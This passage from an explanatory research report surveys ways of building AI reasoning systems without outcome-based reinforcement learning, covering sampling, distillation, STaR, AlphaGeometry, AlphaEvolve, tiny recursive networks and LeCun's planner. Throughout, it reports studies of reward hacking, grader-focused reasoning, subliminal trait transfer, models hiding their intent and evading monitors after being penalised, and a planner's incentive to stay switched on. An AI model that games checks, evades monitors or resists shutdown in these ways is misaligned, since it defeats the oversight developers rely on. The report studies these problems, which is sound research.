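where a depends on the model and b on the type of task. For MATH-500, b is 0.6, so when the RL model goes from one attempt to 16, the base model needs only about 5.3 times as many attempts as before to keep up. For GPQA and a test of following instructions, b is 1, so the base model's budget has to grow as fast as the RL model's. For AIME the best fit was 0, which would mean that a fixed budget always suffices, but 0.6 fitted the few AIME problems about equally well.

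The rule predicted the RL model's scores with an average error of 3.41 points on Qwen2.5-7B. A much simpler prediction, based on the base model's most probable output, had an error of 3.70, so the rule adds little. When the team allowed up to 256 attempts on AIME, the average error there rose to 12.5 points. The study supports the view that RL reduces the number of attempts needed on moderately hard problems.

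### The cost per answer

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training, but the trained model then generates each answer only once. Power sampling uses extra compute on every question. In Karan and Du's loop, each round rewrites half of the existing text on average. For an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and M rounds per block, the loop generates about MT²/(4B) tokens, which is MT/(4B) times as many as ordinary sampling. With M = 10, T = 679 and B = 192, it generates 8.84 times as many.

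The multiplier grows with the length of the answer. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' RL model wrote 6,504 tokens per response. Power sampling an answer of that length would take about 32 times as many tokens as writing it once, even with the 512-token blocks that their settings imply.

Newer samplers cut the waiting time. Azizi and colleagues found that the original loop took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long. Power-SMC is fast because it runs 64 candidates in parallel on one graphics processor, using capacity that would otherwise sit idle. It still needs the computation of writing 64 answers, so a company whose processors are already busy with other users would save much less.

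Training takes less compute than power sampling if the model will answer enough questions. Zhang and colleagues' main RL run took 460 steps, each with 128 questions and eight attempts per question, or about 471,000 attempts in total. Power sampling takes 8.84 times the compute of normal sampling, so its extra compute would equal that of those attempts after about 60,000 questions. This rough calculation ignores the compute needed to update the model and differences in answer length, but a widely used model handles far more than 60,000 questions. Power sampling makes sense for a few valuable questions, or for tasks with no checker to train against.

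### What happens to goal-seeking

Power sampling never changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't reinforce behaviors for the results they produce. But it makes outputs that are already probable under the base model more common. Ji and colleagues warn that this could amplify dangerous knowledge or biases as easily as mathematical skill. The same would apply to any human aims that the model picked up from its training text, as Bengio argues it did.

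The method also looks ahead, since it favours early tokens that lead to probable text later. Talwar and colleagues describe an exact link to RL. When RL includes a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where r(x) is the reward. If r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x), this becomes p(x)^α, the target of power sampling. Power sampling therefore aims for the same policy as RL that rewards a model for writing text its base model finds probable. This reward depends only on the text, not on whether the answer is right or what it does to a reader. By Bengio and colleagues' definition this is still a little goal-directed, but the goal is as confined as a chess program's.

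Picking answers by outcome is more worrying. If a checker or reward model chooses the highest-scoring of N answers, the system as a whole optimises that score, even though nobody trained the model that generates the answers to do so. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N can make reward hacking worse, because the system is more likely to find an output that exploits the scorer's errors. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and a cheat always gets the top score, a system with N = 100 returns a cheat about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

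Unlike GRPO, selection leaves the model's own rate of cheating at 1%, and the developer can remove the pressure by removing the selector. Fine-tuning on the selected answers, as STaR does, would build the selection into the model. Evolutionary program search repeats the cycle of proposing and selecting, with each round building on the previous round's winners. It can also optimise hard without changing the model.

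Sampling is harder to use with agents, which Ji and colleagues leave for future work. Karan and Du's loop improves an answer by rewriting it, but an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. A developer could instead have the model write many plans before the agent acts, and use a selector to choose the one with the best predicted result. The system would then be goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, even though the model had no training on results.

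## Can reasoning be taught by imitation alone?

Unlike sampling methods, imitation changes the model, but it does not involve scoring the model's attempts. The developer trains the model on existing written reasoning, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This works very well on mathematics and code, sometimes better than applying RL to a model of the same size. But most of the reasoning that developers use comes from models that someone else trained by RL.

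### A thousand examples

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out solutions to about 59,000 questions, most of them mathematical. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that ordinary Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring longer solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 8 before fine-tuning.

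The s1 model solved two more problems with a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" was added, it reread the word and found three. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, inserting the same word into a base model's text made the model less accurate. The s1 model had been trained on long solutions and received the word only when it was about to finish, which may explain the difference.

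*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples with the same starting model and reached 57.1% on the same test. It measured the starting model at 16.5%, not 26.7%, probably because it averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem. Gaps of a few points mean little on a 30-problem test. The gains also carried over to Chinese-language school exams, although the training data contained no Chinese problems.

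Ye and colleagues think so few examples suffice because the model already has the mathematical knowledge and only needs to see how to use it in long chains of reasoning. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples. That model has the same size and architecture, but its pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise takes the s1 result to mean that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

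Yue's and Venhoff's teams, by contrast, found signs that distillation teaches a model to do things it couldn't do before. Their results may be compatible with the earlier ones, because both teams studied models that DeepSeek had distilled with 800,000 examples. A thousand examples might bring out abilities the model already has, while several hundred thousand might add new ones.

### A million examples

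Smaller models seem to need far more data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a fine-tuning set and trained successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on 17,000 examples scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME, the one trained on 114,000 scored 29.3%, and the last, trained on 1.2 million, scored 69.0%. The researchers also improved the questions and changed the teacher between versions, so quantity doesn't account for all of the rise.

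That last model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over 12 benchmarks. Other groups had used RL to train two models of the same size, starting from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and these averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. Imitation with a better data set therefore slightly outdid imitation followed by RL.

DeepSeek ran a more direct comparison. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by RL for over 10,000 steps, and separately fine-tuned a Qwen model of that size on 800,000 examples made with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

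| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model trained by RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model fine-tuned on R1's output | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The student beat the RL-trained model on every test but didn't match its teacher. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the much larger teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes less compute to make a small model good, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale RL.

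### Learning to act from demonstrations

Imitation has also produced fairly good agents. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded runs in which a teacher model worked through programming and command-line tasks. The student averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, up from 22.8% before training. Two models that other groups had trained from Qwen3-32B with RL averaged 26.9% and 26.7%.

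The RL models had only about 4,500 training examples each, so the comparison is partly between a large, varied training set and a small one. All three also started from a model that Qwen had already put through RL. Imitation is a strong method for agents, but RL still added something when Raoof and colleagues used it after SFT. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained with both did better than their best model with a single stage of training.

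The researchers also found that training worked better when they kept the recorded runs in which the teacher had taken more turns. Nobody rewarded the student for persisting, but these runs gave it more examples of persistence to imitate. Zhu and colleagues found that RL improves agents largely by teaching them to recover from mistakes and continue, and good demonstrations may teach the same habit.

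### Who wrote the reasoning?

*OpenThoughts* first used R1 as its teacher, then QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team used Gemini, then replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's for s1.1. RL shaped R1 and QwQ, and very probably Gemini's reasoning too. A developer who fine-tunes on these models' output therefore still relies on RL that another company ran.

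This weakens Byrnes's argument for imitation, that a model trained by copying stays within the range of things people write. R1's solutions are partly outside that range because R1 learned some of its habits from a reward. A model trained on those solutions is imitating the kind of system Byrnes warns about.

Developers could avoid this problem by using people's solutions, but they often don't, even when they have them. The s1 questions include 182 from Stanford's doctoral examinations in statistics. These came with handwritten solutions, but the s1 team had Gemini write new ones. When Guha and colleagues compared sources of questions, they had R1 answer every question, even those that already had answers. DeepSeek reports that models trained on good output from a teacher model consistently beat those trained directly on human-written data.

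A likely reason is that people leave most of their thinking out. A published solution gives the steps that worked, without the false starts or the checking. R1, by contrast, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality, from ones that mostly listed steps to ones that explained and checked each step. Models trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the worst. Each level could include work by both people and models, so the experiment can't show whether a careful human explanation is as good as R1's.

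A thousand solutions is few enough for people to write. If each took an expert a full day, fifty experts could finish in a month. *LIMO* included some solutions from human experts, but it mixed them with output from R1 and other models. It also used R1 to help decide which problems were hard enough to include.

Computer programs and weaker models can also supply the reasoning that a model imitates. Cai and colleagues wrote a search program that solves number puzzles and records its dead ends, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these records. After fine-tuning and then RL, the model's score on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target, rose from 0.4% to 69.7%. This result doesn't show how much imitation alone improved the model.

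STaR, in which a model learns from its own successes, needs neither a strong teacher nor a large supply of human solutions. Zelikman and colleagues began with GPT-J, a language model that predates reasoning models, and about ten worked examples for each type of problem. GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained to give only the answers. But STaR keeps only reasoning that ends in the right answer.

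### Keeping only the right answers

Selecting by the answer is a form of RL, as the STaR paper recognised. To see exactly why, take one question, and let p_θ(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y. The reward r(y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. RL tries to raise the average reward, which is here the same as the probability P of a right answer:

$$P(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

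The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

$$\nabla P = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = P \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ is right}\big]$$

Wrong responses drop out of the sum because their reward is 0. The policy gradient is then the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, averaged over the model's own right responses and multiplied by how often it is right. If a model gets two of eight attempts right, a policy-gradient update changes the parameters in the same direction as discarding the six wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the two right ones.

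GRPO also lowers the probability of the six wrong attempts. On average over fresh samples, this doesn't change the direction of the update for a given question, because raising the probability of right responses already lowers that of wrong ones, but it does make the estimate less noisy. The methods also weight questions differently. If the developer keeps one right response for every question the model solves, the update follows ∇P/P, the gradient of log P, which gives hard questions more weight. According to *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), several popular RL methods also amount to raising some increasing function of P when the reward is either right or wrong.

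The match is exact only while the examples come from the current model. In practice developers collect a batch and train on it for many steps, during which the model moves away from the one that wrote the batch. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning still raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out in full, takes the ratio u of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the model that wrote it. The average reward is then

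$$P = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,u\, r\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,(1 + \log u)\, r\,]$$

because u is never smaller than 1 + log u. The parameters affect the right-hand side only through the log-probability of the right responses, which is exactly what fine-tuning raises.

At u = 1 the two sides are equal. When a right response has become ten times as likely, u is 10 but 1 + log u is only 3.3, so fine-tuning gives much less credit for the change than RL would. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a model trained without failed attempts tends to stay close to whatever produced its examples, so progress stalls until the developer collects new examples.

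If the developer fine-tunes on one large batch until the model stops changing, the model writes what the old model would have written, restricted to right answers. RL with a KL penalty leads to nearly the same result. Its best policy multiplies the old probability of each right response by e^{1/β}, where β is the strength of the penalty, so the probability of a wrong response approaches zero as β shrinks. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives a general version of this equivalence for fine-tuning that weights examples by reward.

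Filtering therefore spreads unrewarded traits just as RL does. In the earlier example, the model looks at the grading script in 40% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. One round of copying only the successes raises the share of attempts in which it looks from 40% to 50%. If the success rates stay the same, a second round raises it to 60% and a third to 69%.

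A developer who does filtered imitation in rounds can read the selected text before training on it and stop after a few rounds, whereas R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. This makes filtered imitation easier to supervise than most RL, but it is still training on outcomes.

Imitating a stronger teacher differs from STaR here because it doesn't need the filter. In the s1 data, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct, and the team kept the wrong ones on purpose, to teach the process of reasoning. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers and found that none helped significantly. For a model learning from itself, selection is essential. Training on its own unselected output changes nothing on average, since

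$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

All the improvement in STaR comes from information about which answers were right. In distillation, the improvement comes from the teacher model, but teachers such as R1 and QwQ gained much of their own skill from the same kind of information.

### A teacher that scores each token

Ordinary distillation has a weakness. The student sees only text that the teacher wrote, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher comment. For each token of the student's text, the training program computes

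$$s_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and makes the token more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is log 3, about +1.10. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the score is −2.30.

This has the form of RL, since the student makes attempts and receives scores, but no one has to check the final answer. If the developer credits each score only to its own token, the method also fits the looser meaning of "without RL" introduced at the start, in which each step is credited on its own merits. If each token also gets credit for later scores, the student learns to choose tokens that lead to text to which the teacher assigns high probability, which reintroduces some looking ahead.

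Whether imitation avoids outcome rewards depends on the teacher, because an RL-trained teacher's probabilities already reflect which tokens led to reward. To avoid outcome rewards entirely, a developer could use a base model with worked examples in its prompt as the teacher, and train the same model to reason that way without the prompt. The student would probably perform about as well as the prompted model, which is well short of R1.

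### What else the student learns

Even if the student's own training contains no reward, the teacher's text might carry the teacher's tendencies. Cloud and colleagues reported a startling case of this in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
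2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask this student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

If a model can pick up another model's preference for cats by training on lists of numbers it generated, a model trained on correct proofs might also pick up reward-seeking from the model that wrote them, and reading the proofs would not reveal it.

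Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on of adjustable size. In the wolf experiment, 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers mentioned wolves before training, and 50.4% did after training with a medium-sized add-on. When the researchers removed the system prompt that had accompanied the training examples, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters.

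*LIMO* and *OpenThoughts-Agent* both used full fine-tuning, so this hidden route is probably not a major worry for such models. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. A tendency to think about graders also may not be passed on in the same way as a preference for wolves.

Training on reasoning can also pass on a tendency that is visible in the reasoning itself. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an imitation experiment, which 1a3orn used to argue that clean data can teach cheating. In each problem, one of the listed tests was wrong. When a system prompt encouraged special cases, GPT-4o-mini wrote them 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones and checked the set by hand, which left 146 examples.

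Fine-tuning on these solutions with the prompt removed made the model cheat more on new problems of the same type. A control model, trained on the same solutions with the prompt left in, cheated less than it had before fine-tuning.

The reasoning in the honest examples suggests why. Half of it mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% identified one as wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition for the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning reinforced both the idea of adding the condition and the correct function. Commenters proposed training on the code without the reasoning, which would test this explanation, and the researchers agreed that it would be informative.

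They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it. Because the effect transferred between different models, the researchers concluded that it was not purely subliminal. They do not think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat, and they tested it only on this kind of task.

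The experiment resembles distillation in that a developer who collects a reasoning model's correct solutions also collects the reasoning that accompanies them, whatever its subject. In Apollo's prompt-based tests, o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts. A filter that checks only answers would let that reasoning through, and a student model would learn to produce it.

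Developers can remove unwanted reasoning more safely in imitation than in RL. A model penalised during RL for thinking about graders may learn to hide the thought. With distillation, the developer can delete or rewrite such passages before the student sees them, and the teacher has no incentive to disguise its reasoning because it gets no feedback. This helps only with tendencies that show in the text. Persistence would be hard to edit out, because it makes up much of the long runs that are the best demonstrations.

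Researchers could measure how much of R1's tendency to follow the grader passes to its 32-billion-parameter student by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to both models. If R1 followed the grader and the student didn't, a developer could keep the RL-trained teacher in the laboratory and release only the student.

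## What reasoning systems have been built on other designs?

Sampling and imitation leave the reasoning to a language model. Other systems give some or all of it to a symbolic engine, an evolutionary search or a small network that revises its own answer. Several of these systems reason very well without rewarding the model for its results, but only on narrow kinds of problem. The more general designs tend either to optimise for outcomes in another part of the system or to rely on models trained with RL.

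### Geometry with a symbolic engine

Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Its symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows. But the engine can't add points to the figure, and many proofs need them. For example, you can prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles by marking the midpoint of the third side and joining it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves.

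AlphaGeometry gets such points from a language model. As *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it, the engine deduces everything it can, the model proposes a likely point, and the two alternate until the engine reaches the target statement. There were too few human proofs to train the model on, so the researchers generated their own:

1. A program draws a random figure, and the engine deduces facts about it.
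2. The program picks one of those facts and traces back the shortest set of steps that led to it.
3. If the proof uses a point that the fact itself doesn't involve, that point becomes an example of a useful addition.
4. The model learns to predict the text of these proofs.

Unlike STaR, this procedure has no failed attempts to discard, because whatever the engine deduces becomes a theorem with a proof. Training is therefore plain text prediction. The search does aim at a result when it solves a problem, but it can only add points to a figure.

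The system learned from 100 million synthetic examples and solved 25 of 30 IMO problems. The network may have contributed less than that score suggests. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that older symbolic methods solve 21 of the 30 on a laptop, with five minutes per problem. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), adding points at random solved 25, and hand-written rules for choosing the points raised this to 28.

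*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solves 84% of the geometry problems from 25 years of IMO contests, up from 54%. Its formal language can express 88% of those problems. The system can't attempt the rest, or anything outside geometry.

An agent trained with RL has since outperformed AlphaGeometry2. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the agent, which solved 44 of 50 IMO geometry problems, including every one that AlphaGeometry2 had solved. It used 13,000 training examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry2. General-purpose models now handle the whole IMO, not just geometry. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a Chinese company's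 language model got full marks in July 2026. The best AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier.

### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which DeepMind also published in January 2024, keeps a language model fixed and uses it to write programs. An evaluator runs and scores each program, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next attempt. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line; the largest previously known set had 496. Its developers reported that the choice of model mattered little as long as the model had been trained on enough code. They also tried StarCoder, an open model trained only to predict code, so this kind of search does not require a model trained with RL.

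AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the idea to longer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system repeatedly picks programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, and adds the best correct results to the database. It can keep several separate populations so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs.

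Keeping partial progress makes this much more powerful than choosing the best of many independent answers. Suppose a good program needs 20 successive improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next one. The chance that a single independent answer includes all 20 is 1 in 10⁶⁰. If the system saves each improvement, it needs about 20,000 attempts on average.

The whole system therefore optimises hard for outcomes, although the search doesn't change the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem. But keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent reward hacking. The mathematician Terence Tao, who used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, found it extremely good at exploiting flaws in the checking code, for example with degenerate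 solutions that scored well but didn't solve the intended problem.

AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions can be scored automatically, which includes a lot of mathematics and engineering but excludes most everyday questions. Writing the scoring method can also be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

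AlphaEvolve is also a poor demonstration of reasoning without RL, because it used Google's Gemini 2.0 models, whose training very probably included RL. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. It also got strong results with open-weight models, but most such models have been trained with RL too. Running the same search with a base model would show how much these systems' results depend on RL.

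### Small networks that revise an answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) does not use a language model. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained this network of 27 million parameters on about 1,000 puzzles with their solutions. One part of the network updates quickly and the other slowly, and the network passes its internal state through both many times before giving an answer. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples and apply it to a new grid.

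The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is simpler and does better. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, used one two-layer network with 7 million parameters, which keeps a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, both in the form of numbers. Given a puzzle x, it works as follows:

1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and the current z.
2. It updates y once, using the new z.
3. It repeats both steps three times, which completes one round of improvement.
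4. It does up to 16 such rounds, each starting from the y and z that the last one produced.

That comes to 336 passes through the same small network. During training, the developer compares the draft with the correct solution after every round and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This is supervised learning, with a separate correction for each square of the grid and no reward for a successful attempt.

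HRM did contain a little RL. During training, a small component learned when to stop working on a puzzle, with a reward of 1 for stopping on a correct answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced it with an ordinary prediction of whether the current draft was right, and accuracy on hard Sudokus stayed about the same (87.4%, against 86.1% with the RL component).

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
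|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The comparison makes the small networks look better than they are. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on the first benchmark and 2% on the second. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then changed one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the two-speed design mattered little. Increasing the rounds of revision from one to eight doubled the score.

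Most of the performance also came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles, though never on those puzzles' answers. HRM scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, compared with 41% when the training set also included 560 other puzzles. HRM receives each puzzle as an input grid and an identifying code, and learns during training which rule belongs to which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't seen. TRM also learns a separate code for each puzzle, so both need further training before they can solve a new one, whereas R1 can read the examples in its prompt.

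Do these networks optimise for outcomes inside their loops? Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, show that a round of revision can be written as a step of RL. If the network gives answer a the probability π(a) before the round and π⁺(a) after it, then

$$A(a) = \log \pi^+(a) - \log \pi(a)$$

plays the role of the advantage in RL. Suppose the network is torn between 3 and 7 for a Sudoku square, with probability 0.5 each, and after a round gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The advantage of 3 is +0.47 and that of 7 is −0.92. The round helped if 3 is correct.

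This is weak evidence of goal-seeking, because any shift from one set of probabilities to another can be written this way. Writing it this way was still useful for training. The team gave the network a partly corrupted copy of the solution as its target in each round, with less corruption each time, and needed 18 times fewer passes for similar performance.

Successors have raised scores more than they have widened the range of tasks. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced the separate draft and notes with a single state, part of which changes slowly, and read the answer only from the slow part. Their network scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. They cite 53.8% and 16.0% for the Universal Reasoning Model, which has twice as many layers and was trained for twice as long. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had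 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%.

The main attempt to make the design general is HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*HRM-Text*, 2026) trained it from scratch for about $1,500 to predict the responses to instructions. It scored 56.2% on MATH, in the range of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer with the same data, objective and training compute scored 48.4%, so the design accounts for about eight points. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

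HRM-Text was not trained with RL, but some of its training data came from reasoning models. The researchers deleted the thinking text from those examples so that training would focus on the final answers and the model would reason internally. Models trained with RLVR wrote most of the deleted text and presumably many of the answers that remained.

### Reasoning as finding a low energy

An energy-based model takes a question and a proposed answer and gives them a single number, the energy, which is low when the two fit together. To answer a question x, it starts from a rough guess y and repeatedly moves it downhill:

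$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \eta \, \frac{\partial E(x, y_k)}{\partial y}$$

where η is the step size. Suppose the question is which number, doubled, gives 6, and the energy is (2y − 6)². Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the guesses are 2.4, 2.88 and 2.976, and they approach 3. In a real system, a neural network learns the energy function from correct answers and corrupted ones. Harder questions can get more steps.

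Nothing here rewards an attempt for its effects. The search optimises how well an answer fits the question, much as power sampling favours text to which the base model assigns high probability. However, a trained network may assign a low energy to some wrong answers, and a thorough search will find them.

Du, Mao and Tenenbaum used this approach in 2024 on Sudoku and other structured problems. Their system could take more steps to solve puzzles harder than those it had trained on. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to text prediction, with models of under a billion parameters. Glass and colleagues report that a related method, which repeatedly removes noise from a draft, reached 99.90% on hard Sudokus in 2026. These results leave open whether energy-based models can match RL on open-ended reasoning in language.

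### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued against relying on RL, mainly because it needs so many trials. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change a situation. The world model learns from observation, mostly of video, and predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is developing this approach.

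To act, the system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost:

$$a_1^*, \dots, a_T^* = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where f is the world model, s_t is the predicted situation after action t, and C is a cost that the developers specify, with help from a network trained to predict future costs.

This design avoids RL without avoiding goals. It selects actions for the future states they bring about, which is Bengio and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness. It is also closer than any language model to the ideal planner for which the argument about instrumental goals is strongest. If staying switched on lowers the predicted cost, a good enough search will find plans that keep it on. (Bengio's Scientist AI would also contain a model of the world, but no planner that acts on it.)

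LeCun considers the design safer because developers could build guardrails into the cost, and the system could do nothing except minimise it. Turner argued that an RL-trained model may end up pursuing something other than its reward. In LeCun's design, developers know what objective the system pursues because they can read it, and they can change it without retraining the world model. But they still have to write it correctly. If the cost measures how much dirt a camera sees, the system could minimise it by covering the camera instead of cleaning.

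The working systems are far from able to exploit such gaps. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it compares possible movements of a robot arm, makes the one whose predicted outcome looks most like the picture, and plans again. When also given pictures of the intermediate stages, it succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else.

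## Can the reward be changed so that it teaches less goal-seeking?

A developer who wants to keep both the language model and RL could change what RL rewards. Penalising cheating can backfire. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* that OpenAI researchers found that punishing a reasoning model for cheating made it better at hiding its intent. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) saw a small model learn to evade monitors that had been highly accurate before training. Some other proposals change which results an action gets credit for. Others still reward results but change the tasks, the prompt or the training mix.

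### Scoring each step

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued that developers should supervise how a system works instead of what it achieves. They wanted systems built from steps that people can understand and check. Such a system could work on problems like long-range policy, where results take decades to appear, because people could check its steps without waiting for the results. Training would also be less likely to teach the system to game a measure of success, since it would not use one.

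The early experiments were in mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems and found that training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps. But getting the steps right required feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. At best, 3.4% of their models' right answers rested on faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

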